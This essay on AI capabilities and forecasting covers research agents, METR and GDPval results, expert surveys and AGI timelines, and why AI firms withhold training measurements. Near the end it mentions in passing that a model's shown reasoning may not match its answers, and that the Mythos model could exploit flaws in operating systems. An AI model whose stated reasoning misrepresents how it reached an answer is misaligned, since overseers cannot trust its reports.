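Choosing a good question and recognising a convincing answer are a large part of AI research. Kirgis and colleagues tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 questions from two unpublished projects intended for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers behind the original projects rejected both results. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced much the same outcome. Two projects are a small sample, and people who have spent months on a question may be hard to satisfy, but the agents were clearly not limited by their engineering.

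METR's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which a person and an agent achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Volunteers had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, and METR estimated that each further 1% improvement cost about $2,500 in human labour. Six models worked on the problem with up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 achieved speedups of about 1% and 1.5%. The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, and above those budgets human labour achieved more for the same money. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable, but that many of them were not very original.

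Every attempt here could be scored with a stopwatch, so a lack of feedback can't explain the result. No easy improvements were left, and according to METR's interviews with two of the most active contributors, most human effort goes into ideas that fail. Progress depends on choosing which ideas are worth an expensive test. All six models were older than GPT-6 Astra, so a repeat with newer models might well go better.

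The firms report more impressive figures for their own research. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude still worked under human supervision when it led, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR investigated for eleven weeks and found that much of the acceleration came from using AI as an assistant. OpenAI announced in September that it had an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks under human direction, including ones that take a skilled researcher a few days. In October, its agents completed only about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own, which suggests that human direction matters a great deal.

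Two studies from autumn 2025 tested AI on paid work outside AI, with very different results. For *GDPval*, OpenAI had experienced professionals in 44 occupations write tasks based on their jobs, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals compared the models' work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. They judged Claude Opus 4.1's work to be as good as the expert's or better in just under half of cases, and by December OpenAI reported about 71% for GPT-5.2. In the *Remote Labor Index*, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI gave agents 240 complete freelance projects, including animation, architecture and game design. The best agent produced work that a reasonable client would accept on 2.5% of the projects.

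*GDPval* supplied all the information a worker needed and required one document or file, with no further contact. The freelance projects typically took people longer and required several kinds of software, and a submission failed if any important part was missing or badly made. Both studies are too old to show how good current systems are. In May 2026 Marcus guessed that Mythos Preview would score below 20% on the freelance projects, perhaps below 10%. A score near either figure would still be several times the 2025 result.

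### Feedback, length and judgement

Systems do best on tasks where they get quick feedback on whether they are right. Even within AI research, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. Epoch AI warns that the faster progress it has measured since 2024 may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to verify. Mowshowitz, who is otherwise impressed by the systems of late 2026, says they are still remarkably bad at writing, even though they have had more examples of it than of anything else.

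The existing studies can't separate the effect of a task's length from the effect of how hard it is to check, because long projects usually need more judgement too. The Riemann proof suggests that length alone is not the obstacle, at least when a person sets the direction and a computer can check the steps. As an example outside mathematics and programming, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) includes a history professor's report that GPT-6.2 Astra identified the creator of an anonymous sketchbook from 1808 in 22 minutes and found a new archival source while doing so. A historian could check this result too, by going to the archive.

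Without such a source, a 50% success rate is much less useful. A company that asks an agent for ten market strategies may get five good ones, but someone has to identify them, which takes much of the skill the company hoped to avoid paying for.

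## What experts and forecasters believe

Researchers who know these measurements well still disagree about how far the present approach can go. The figure they quote most often comes from a March 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society covering the whole field. In the report's survey of the AAAI community, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

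### The AAAI survey

According to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025), a panel of 24 experienced researchers worked on the report between summer 2024 and spring 2025. AAAI (2025) reports that 475 people answered the accompanying survey. Two-thirds gave a university as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research, and about a fifth of all respondents were students.

Respondents chose which topics to comment on, so fewer than 475 people may have answered the question about AGI. About 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose embodied AI (robots and other systems with a body). If the share who chose AGI was in that range, the 76% figure is based on roughly 150 to 260 people.

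The press often narrowed the question. For example, Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported that 76% of respondents doubted that scaling large language models would lead to general intelligence, but AAAI had asked about current AI approaches in general. By early 2025, those included reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, tools and long reasoning. The question therefore covers the broad version of the claim, and doubts about that version also apply to the strict one.

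Respondents could answer "unlikely" whether they thought AGI needed one modest addition, such as a better memory, or a foundation other than neural networks. Answers elsewhere in the survey suggest that many thought a large addition was needed. Of those who took the questions on reasoning, 62% thought at least half of the techniques for human-level reasoning would have to come from symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic. Language models have since solved very hard mathematical problems by reasoning in ordinary words, though the Riemann proof also relied on Lean, which is a symbolic program.

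The panel's own list of shortcomings has aged better. The Decoder reports that it included long-term planning, continual learning and memory for particular events.

A month later, Tech Brew (2025) described another survey of AI researchers, in which 51% said that AI research will inevitably lead to AGI and 24% disagreed. This is consistent with the AAAI result, because researchers can expect AGI and still doubt that scaling current methods will produce it.

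### Forecasts of when AGI will arrive

Most surveys ask when general intelligence will arrive. In an October 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues estimated when machines would outperform humans at every task. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, questioned a panel of experts in April and May 2026. It also questioned superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records on other subjects. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, anyone can enter a prediction and revise it.

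| Forecast | Made in | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | October 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| AI Impacts | October 2023 | Machines can do every occupation | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047 |
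| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | July 2026 | One system passes a short list of tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | July 2026 | One system passes harder tests, including a robotic one | October 2032 |

The institute's two dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which its median expert thinks is 80% likely. Without that condition, the experts' estimates give only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

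Definitions explain some of the spread. The harder Metaculus question requires a system that could assemble a detailed model car from instructions, while many definitions of AGI leave out physical work. But the 69-year gap between the two AI Impacts answers is hard to justify. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review largely drafted by language models, attributes the gap to the time that economic deployment takes. AI Impacts, however, had told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that outperform people at every task should be able to do every occupation at about the same time. The most likely explanation is that "every occupation" sounds further away.

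Sarma and colleagues also report that changing how the question is asked shifts forecasts by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median forecast for when AI will outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. The release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the surveys was a good reason to revise forecasts, but such a large shift in little more than a year makes the median a weak guide to what AI will be able to do by mid-century.

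The AI Impacts survey also had a low response rate. It invited about 20,000 researchers, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, so about 14% took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former AAAI president, declined and objected to how the survey framed its questions about human extinction. He later sat on the AAAI panel. If others with his views also declined the AI Impacts survey but answered AAAI's, the two surveys drew on somewhat different parts of the field.

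Even if we knew when AGI would arrive, we would not know which method would produce it. Suppose a researcher gives scaling a 20% chance of producing AGI by 2040 and, if it fails, gives some new method a 50% chance by the same year. Her overall forecast is $0.2 + 0.8\times 0.5 = 60\%$, even though she thinks scaling will probably fail. In autumn 2024, Yann LeCun and Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, expected similar dates but disagreed about how to get there. Altman had written that superintelligence might be a few thousand days away, and LeCun replied that this agreed with his own estimate of several years, if not a decade, for human-level AI.

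### Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Legg

Altman is one of the most direct defenders of scaling. Speaking at Stanford, he called betting against it "quite misguided", according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*. His main evidence was that an OpenAI model had recently disproved a long-studied mathematical conjecture, which he took to show that language models can find new knowledge. He conceded that the models "seem much worse than people" at very long tasks that need good judgement. OpenAI's internal success rates and the rejected NeurIPS projects are consistent with that concession.

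Dario Amodei has relied on the same regularities since before ChatGPT. He holds that a few ingredients, chiefly compute, data and a training objective that scales, matter far more than clever techniques, and in February 2026 he said that reinforcement learning was following the pattern of pretraining. In January 2025, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026), he expected AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" within two to three years, which means by January 2028.

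Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has shortened his timeline for human-level AI the fastest. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) lists his estimates: five to ten years in December 2025, around 2030 or sooner in May 2026, and two to three years in October. The far end of his range moved from 2035 to 2029 in ten months. The Free Press Journal notes that other outlets give different figures for his earlier estimates, so it is uncertain exactly how his timeline changed. Part of his confidence comes from progress in AI agents.

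Hassabis is less committed to scaling than his dates suggest. In December 2025 he said scaling would be at least a key component of AGI and might be all of it, but that he suspected one or two breakthroughs were still needed. The following April he named continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning as unsolved problems. If continual learning means updating the model's parameters, the broad version of the claim doesn't cover it, so Hassabis could be right about 2029 even if the broad version is false.

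Shane Legg, another DeepMind co-founder, gave the same forecast for almost 15 years. IT之家's *谷歌 DeepMind 联合创始人：到 2028 年人类有 50% 的可能实现 AGI* traces it to late 2011, when he put the chance of human-level AI by 2028 at 50%. He based it on expected growth in computing power and data, long before modern language models existed. In September 2026 he was still "comfortable" with 50% and thought it premature to say that AGI had arrived, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. By the end of November he had raised the figure to 65%. Inc. Russia links the increase to that month's results in mathematics and physics, many of which nobody had independently checked.

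The increase is modest. Legg's odds went from 1:1 to about 1.9:1, so he treated the new evidence as not quite twice as likely if AGI arrives by 2028 as if it doesn't. A larger change took place while his forecast stayed at 50%. Suppose that in 2011 he had given AGI a 40% chance of arriving by September 2026. Once it had failed to arrive, 60 percentage points of his original forecast would have remained possible, only 10 of them for arrival by 2028, so his figure should have dropped to 17%. Keeping it at 50% meant that he had become more confident or that his standard for AGI had become easier to meet.

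Legg's current standard is fairly low. He defines "minimal AGI" as a system that can do the mental tasks most people typically do, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. He would consider it confirmed if teams with full access to the system searched for weaknesses for months and found none. He expects "full AGI", which could also produce new scientific theories, three to six years later, or around 2031 to 2034. Hassabis means something closer to full AGI. One test he proposes is whether a system trained only on knowledge from before 1911 can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Both founders mention 2028, but Hassabis expects the more demanding system at least two years earlier than Legg does.

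### The doubters, and Sutskever

By February 2025, LeCun had rejected the claim in a remark to the news agency AFP that Fortune (2025) reprinted alongside the AAAI result. His reasons concern the senses, planning and compounding errors. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company that is building his preferred alternative, and he repeated his conclusion in September 2026.

In September 2024, Gary Marcus criticised an OpenAI employee for "misleading" the public by suggesting that AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis, according to *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026). Two days after the announcement of a proof, Marcus called it "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026). He argued that it did not mean AGI had arrived, because an AGI would not have needed an exceptional mathematician to guide it.

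Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, drew the opposite conclusion from the same proof. Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals* reports his view that AI has now exceeded the intellectual difficulty of nearly every major field. He says that in other fields models lack domain knowledge, context and know-how, not raw intelligence. Whether they can acquire these on the job, through continual learning, is still an open question. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* acknowledges that Wang's kind of inference may fail altogether, and that models may be able to solve the hardest mathematical problems but still struggle to plan a wedding.

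Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, wrote in *AI scaling myths* (2024) that there was "virtually no chance" that scaling alone would lead to AGI. They argued that scaling laws predict loss, not abilities, that good training data was running out, and that the market was pushing firms towards smaller models. The first argument still holds, but the other two look weaker now that pretraining has improved again. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argued that even very capable AI will take decades to change the economy, because organisations adapt slowly and risky uses need caution. This could be true even in a world that has AGI by most of the definitions given earlier.

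Ilya Sutskever was among the strongest advocates of scaling when he was at OpenAI, but he now holds a middle position. In November 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel that models generalise dramatically worse than people despite their test scores, so he thinks the field needs an age of research. He added a few days later that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but that something important would still be missing. He estimated that a system that learns as well as a person is 5 to 20 years away.

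François Chollet became less skeptical of language models during 2024. In June he called them an "off-ramp" from the road to AGI, but in December he called o3 a genuine breakthrough after its result on his puzzles. This is better evidence than a change of mood would be, because he had designed the test and models had failed it for five years.

### How past forecasts fared

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed five prominent predictions as settled by September, four of which had failed. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that AI would make radiologists obsolete within five years. Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Marcus offered to bet him a million dollars against it. Amodei expected AI to write 90% of code by September 2025, and Altman expected agents to join the workforce that year.

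The site picks the most prominent predictions, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence about believers in general. Some of its verdicts are also harsh. Altman had written only that agents "may" join the workforce. By May 2026, Anthropic said Claude was writing over 80% of the code the company merged, so Amodei seems to have predicted the trend correctly but got the date wrong, at least inside his own company.

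Forecasters have underestimated AI progress in mathematics at least twice. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think achieved that score in July 2025, with 35 points out of 42. In 2021, forecasters commissioned by Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, expected the best model to score about 13% on a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022, and it scored 50%.

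The solution of the Riemann hypothesis also came earlier than forecasters expected. Häggström reports that the median Metaculus estimate was 2035 only days before the announcement, and that a month earlier the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050. One early result doesn't refute a median, which leaves half the probability for earlier dates, but these forecasts were all too late, and all concerned mathematics. They are a reason to expect that the institute's dates of 2047 and 2050 are too late for mathematical work, and a weaker reason to expect the same for work that can't be checked automatically.

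Sceptics' forecasts have done worst when they named a specific thing that models would never do. In January 2022 LeCun said that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would not learn that an object resting on a table moves when someone pushes the table. The models behind ChatGPT could soon answer such questions. The blogger Scott Alexander, a believer in scaling, made a forecast in 2019 that has held up better. He predicted that GPT-2 would fail to add 4,008 and 2,006, but that a similar program with a thousand times more data and compute would succeed. GPT-3 got about a quarter of four-digit sums right the next year, and later models do them routinely.

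Both sides have also expected too much from single milestones. Andrew Sutherland, the MIT mathematician who compiled Alpöge's proof, said in 2024 that if an AI could prove the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians' jobs would be the least of our problems. The safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky still reads the proof as a warning. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Yudkowsky's argument that the proof's methods should extend to anything one can definitely test, including improvements to AI itself. This argument would support the indirect version of the claim, but it wouldn't cover work without such tests.

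### Interests and inside knowledge

Believers who run AI companies have an interest in sounding confident. Fortune observes that their predictions help justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars on hardware and energy, and some contracts have terms that depend on AGI. Hassabis has acknowledged that he uses urgent language partly to make governments and economists take the subject seriously. Doubters have interests too, since LeCun and Sutskever have both raised large sums for companies that make sense only if current methods are incomplete, and Marcus, Narayanan and Kapoor have written books critical of the industry.

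This doesn't show that anyone is wrong, but it makes experts' concessions more informative than their slogans. Altman had nothing to gain by saying that his models lack judgement on long tasks, nor did Marcus by praising the Riemann proof.

People inside the firms also know things that forecasters don't. The proof came from an unreleased model, and OpenAI's loss had been falling steeply for months before it published the figures. Narayanan, Kapoor and Benedikt Ströbl argued in December 2024 that outsiders should stop deferring to insiders, who had been just as sure about self-driving cars. Inside knowledge probably helps most with the next model or two, which insiders can already test. Beyond that, they are extrapolating like everyone else, though from a better starting point.

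All the surveys here are older than GPT-6 Astra and the Riemann proof, so their respondents might answer differently today. Repeating the AAAI question would not show clearly whether they had changed their minds about scaling, because "current AI approaches" then meant the methods of early 2025, and firms have since added far more reinforcement learning and training on long tasks. A respondent who now said that scaling current approaches was likely to work might only be judging different methods.

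## Why firms keep the work confidential

Firms keep most of the relevant measurements confidential, so their staff can forecast the next model better than outsiders can. The table lists seven things the leading developers usually withhold, what each would help to show, and an organisation that has published it at least once.

| Usually withheld | What it would help to show | Who has published it |
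|---|---|---|
| Model size | Whether better models are larger ones | Microsoft, for MAI-Base-2 (2026) |
| Training data | Whether a test score reflects practice on similar questions | The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, for its OLMo models |
| Training compute | How much progress comes from better methods | Meta, for Llama 3.1 (2024) |
| Losses | Whether pretraining is still improving | OpenAI, for its base models since 2022 |
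| Reasoning traces | How a model reached its answer | DeepSeek, for R1 (2025) |
| Unreleased models | How far public models lag behind | OpenAI, one loss figure (2026) |
| Failed runs | How often scaling disappoints | Meta, in its training log for OPT (2022) |

Failed runs are the hardest to find out about. Meta's 2022 log for OPT, a model of GPT-3's size, records at least 35 manual restarts after hardware failures. Meta disclosed less about Llama 4 Behemoth, a model with nearly two trillion parameters that it announced in April 2025 while still training it. The Wall Street Journal soon reported that engineers were struggling to improve the model enough, and Meta postponed the release without publishing what had gone wrong.

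### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on how much they disclose about their main models. It has 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth a point. Of these, 34 cover the resources that went into a model, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use. One indicator is whether the developer discloses the compute used in the final training run, and another is whether it discloses how far the training data overlaps with the tests. The team asked the firms to report on themselves, and compiled the information for six of them, including Anthropic and DeepSeek, from public sources.

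The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions, but the firms most relevant to the argument about scaling scored much lower.

| Firm | Score in 2025 | Change since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 41 | −6 |
| OpenAI | 35 | −14 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | First year |
| Meta | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | 18 | −37 |
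| xAI | 14 | First year |

According to Stanford CRFM's website *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), six firms, including OpenAI and Google, got no points for information about their models, such as size and architecture. Only 30% of the firms the team contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier. Wan and colleagues also found that no firm adequately disclosed the overlap between its training data and its tests, which outsiders would need to know to tell whether a model can solve a problem or has memorized the answer.

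Part of the fall may come from harder questions, since the criteria changed between the two editions, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). But some firms also stopped publishing information they had previously disclosed. AI21 Labs, for example, gave its training compute in 2024 ($6\times10^{23}$ operations) but not in 2025. A separate Stanford report, the 2026 AI Index, found that developers release most notable models without their training code, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026).

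The total score is also only a rough guide to how much we can learn about scaling, because a firm gets as much credit for reporting its water use as for reporting its compute. IBM's score shows that a large company can disclose nearly everything and stay in business, but IBM sells mainly to other companies, which like to inspect what they buy, and it has no lead at the frontier to protect.

### Competition and safety

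OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, architecture, hardware, training compute, data and training method. It cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition mattered more at the time, but that he expected safety to become as important.

A firm that withholds details for competitive reasons can release them once they are too old to help anyone. If its concern is safety, it should protect the methods that would help someone build a dangerous model, but it could publish the model's size and show the rest to outside experts who agree to keep it confidential. OpenAI kept GPT-4's size secret long after people could freely download better models. By then the number had little commercial value and posed little danger, so habit explains the secrecy about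 as well as either official reason.

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their offices and publish their findings. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as late as 5 October both firms were seeking strict control over what the evaluators could publish. They feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that reviewers it has worked with before control their own conclusions and decide what to publish, though it reserves the right to approve new reviewers' reports. OpenAI said it redacts only confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

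The difficulty is that the same fact can be a trade secret and evidence about risk. A training method that makes a model much better for the same money is both. One could still check whether a firm is protecting secrets or its image by looking at what it removes. Redactions that protect trade secrets should fall on methods and numbers, and leave unwelcome conclusions in place. An evaluator who has seen the full text could confirm this without revealing any of it. (Anthropic has already redacted parts of a METR report on its research.)

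### Reputation

Google held back Meena in 2020, citing concerns about safety and bias. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT came out, CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, had told staff that the company had to move more conservatively than a start-up because wrong answers would do it more harm. His concern looked reasonable in February 2023, when an advertisement for Bard, Google's chatbot based on LaMDA, contained a mistake about the James Webb telescope and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

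LaMDA still had problems with facts when Google announced Bard, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT's release. The risk to Google's reputation was real, but Google accepted it once a competitor threatened its search business.

Competition seems to be why Google began withholding measurements of its language models. Its earlier papers gave the sizes of Meena, LaMDA and PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model from 2022. In May 2023, when Google was adding PaLM 2 to Bard and other products, it withheld the model's size from its technical report. Google became secretive about the science just as it was making its products more available. Concern for reputation can explain why a firm doesn't launch a product, but it is a poor explanation for withholding measurements.

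### Copying

When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it showed users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the reasoning itself. Its stated reasons included competitive advantage, user experience, and a wish to monitor reasoning that nobody had trained to look presentable.

Reasoning traces are very useful for copying a model. In *s1* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 questions with reasoning taken from a Google model. The resulting model beat o1-preview on competition mathematics by up to 27%. By April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information about customers who query their models to train imitations, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. US officials estimate that such copying costs billions of dollars a year in lost profit, though that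 estimate comes from one anonymous source.

The worry about copying is genuine, but hiding a model's reasoning only makes copying more expensive, since an imitator can still learn from the answers. A firm that worried only about copying could show full traces to researchers who sign an agreement not to train on them. If it refused even those researchers, we would have to look for another motive, such as embarrassment at how often the model's reasoning doesn't match its answer.

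### Misuse and theft

In February 2019, OpenAI for the first time withheld a language model over concerns about misuse, fearing that people would use the full version of GPT-2 to produce fake news. It released the model in stages and published the largest version that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The journalist Karen Hao, in an interview with IBM (*Memecahkan 'Kekaisaran AI'*), says OpenAI turned away from open research the same year. She says sharing datasets fell out of favour as firms began to compete harder for money.

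Anthropic made a similar decision in April 2026, with much better evidence of danger. Its Mythos model could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners, who could use it to fix their own software first. iPress' *Anthropic обмежила доступ до Mythos через кіберризики*, which relays a Bloomberg article, mentions two other possible motives. Mythos was expensive to run when Anthropic could barely meet demand for its existing products, and a model with few users is harder to copy.

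If misuse was Anthropic's main concern, the company should widen access after its partners have fixed the flaws or it has built better safeguards. If the main concern was computing capacity, it should widen access when new chips arrive. Some critics suspect another motive. In Hindustan Times' *A Backlash Against Anthropic Is Brewing in Silicon Valley*, Vishal Misra of Columbia University says that public fear of AI gives the company leverage to get favourable regulation. Anthropic says its precautions are necessary.

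The risk of theft is a good reason to guard a model's parameters, because anyone who copies the file has the whole model, but it is a weaker reason to keep a theft secret. In July 2024 The New York Times reported that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and taken details of its technology from staff discussions. OpenAI had told its employees in April 2023 but not the public, reasoning that the hacker hadn't stolen any customer data. Disclosing the break-in a year later, once OpenAI had fixed the vulnerability, would have done little to help another thief.

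### Copyright suits

Meta's paper on its first LLaMA model, in February 2023, listed every training dataset and its share of the total. One of them contained Books3, a collection of pirated books. When authors sued Meta that July, their complaint cited the list. Meta's paper on Llama 2, released the same month, described the training data only as a new mix from publicly available sources.

Disclosing training sources can expose a firm to expensive lawsuits. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a suit by authors. The judge had ruled that training on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not, so the case turned on where the books came from, which a list of sources would reveal.

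Fear of lawsuits doesn't explain everything firms leave out. An author would find little to sue over in a token count, the share of text in each language, or the name of a publisher that has sold a licence. If lawsuits were the only reason, firms would publish these details and withhold the rest. Stanford CRFM reports that firms tend to score poorly on disclosing the basic properties of their data as well as its sources. Some firms may not know what their data contains. Hao says even OpenAI doesn't always know what is in its training sets, because they are too large to check by hand.

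### Duties to investors

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, which subjected it to stricter rules about what it says. American securities law forbids a company to mislead investors and restricts promotion outside the prospectus around a share offering. The law doesn't require a company to disclose everything investors want to know. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence by itself doesn't violate the main anti-fraud rule, though a half-truth can.

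These rules could explain a short delay. Anthropic published its loss curve in December, after the offering and within weeks of OpenAI's. But its mathematician announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the week of the company's debut, so the rules evidently allowed good news. They also require companies to tell all investors at once, which favours publishing over private briefings. We would learn most from a bad result. If a large training run fails and Anthropic reports it as promptly as it announced the proof, its duties to investors are making it more open.

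### Contracts that mention AGI

OpenAI's original 2019 agreement with Microsoft excluded AGI from what Microsoft could license and let OpenAI's board decide when AGI had been achieved. In December 2024, The Information reported that the two companies had since defined AGI as a system able to earn about $100 billion in profits for OpenAI's early investors. Under that definition, a very capable system that could not earn that much would not count as AGI.

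OpenAI and Microsoft changed the terms of their agreement in October 2025. Under the new terms, a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Verification would end OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft. It would also end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030. This gave OpenAI a reason to announce AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute the announcement, but gave neither company an obvious reason to hide AGI.

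Microsoft and OpenAI changed the terms again in April 2026. Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) reports that Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032 but no longer has it exclusively. According to the companies' announcement, the revenue share now runs until 2030, up to a cap, whatever OpenAI's technology achieves. So OpenAI couldn't have been trying to get out of those payments when it suggested in September that AGI had arrived or was close. Under the earlier terms, formally declaring AGI might have saved it money, but it didn't do so, which counts somewhat against the cynical view of its AGI talk.

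### Why OpenAI published its losses

Hindustan Times describes pretraining losses as data that labs typically guard as trade secrets. When Jakub Pachocki published OpenAI's losses, he conceded that they give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". He thought publishing them was still worthwhile because firms can't agree on a limit to AI development without a shared measure of each firm's progress. The harm to OpenAI is probably modest, since a rival can learn from a loss figure how good a model is but very little about how to build it.

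OpenAI also had less noble reasons to publish. It published nothing during the years when its loss was barely moving, and released the series after the curve had turned sharply in its favour. This timing fits both the noble and the less noble explanations, because rapid progress also makes a limit urgent. Better evidence would be whether OpenAI keeps publishing if the curve flattens, and whether it accepts a limit that would bind it before its rivals. PYMNTS notes that Pachocki proposed neither a first limit nor a date.

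Microsoft followed within a day or so. ITHome's *微软 AI 负责人苏莱曼：支持 OpenAI 提高透明度的倡议* reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, promised to share its pretraining progress. With OpenAI's permission, he gave the loss of Microsoft's new base model on OpenAI's own test set as 0.819, close to that of the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic published its curve in December. On 30 November, Mowshowitz had called on Google and the other frontier developers to publish theirs too. He suggested that the numbers need not be comparable between firms at first, because the path of each firm's own models matters most.

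### What silence can mean

Economists have a standard argument that investors should treat a firm's silence as bad news. Suppose investors know that a firm has a result whose quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and that the firm can prove the quality for free. A firm with an excellent result will publish it. Investors then assume that the silent firms are worse than average, so firms with good results publish too. This continues until only a firm with the worst possible result has nothing to gain by publishing. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981.

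It breaks down when publishing is costly. If publishing costs the firm $c$, and every firm below some quality $t$ stays silent, investors will value a silent firm at the average of that group, $t/2$. A firm exactly at $t$ gains nothing either way, so

$$t-c=\frac{t}{2}\quad\Rightarrow\quad t=2c.$$

At a disclosure cost of 0.1, only the firms with the worst fifth of results stay silent, so silence is a bad sign. If the cost rises to 0.4, four-fifths of firms stay silent, including some with very good results.

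In AI, firms also have more to lose by publishing a better result, since a better method is more worth stealing. They therefore have reason to hide both their best methods and their worst failures, and outsiders can't tell which a firm is hiding when it says nothing. OpenAI said nothing about its losses during either the stall or the rapid improvement that followed.

What firms publish can also mislead in both directions. If a company tries a model on 100 open problems and announces only the ten it solved, the announcement is true, but readers can't tell whether the success rate was 10% or 90%. Releasing only the best training runs has a similar effect. If luck and design choices scatter runs normally around a trend, the best of four will be about one standard deviation above it on average, so a graph of released models makes scaling look more dependable than it is. But released models can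 be months behind those in a firm's laboratory, so the public record can understate current abilities.

Suleyman's remarks at a staff meeting in October were a partial disclosure. Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI's GPT-5.6 using less compute* reports that he said Microsoft's new base model was stronger than the one behind GPT-5.6 Sol and had used a quarter of the compute. The comparison was confidential, so nobody outside the company could check it. If ITHome is right that the two models are at a similar level, the loss he published in November allows for a small lead at most.

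He may also have given away more than he intended. Exame reports that Microsoft trained the model on 16,000 Nvidia chips for 38 days. If each chip performed about $10^{15}$ useful operations a second, the run took

$$16{,}000\times 38\times 86{,}400\times 10^{15}\approx 5\times10^{25}\ \text{operations}.$$

OpenAI's model would have used four times that much compute, or about $2\times10^{26}$. This estimate is crude and depends on a boast, but it shows how outsiders can use one firm's publicity to work out what another firm keeps secret.

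Firms sometimes publish unflattering facts too. When Anthropic introduced Mythos, it said the model didn't seem close to replacing research scientists and engineers, especially senior ones.

### What the law requires

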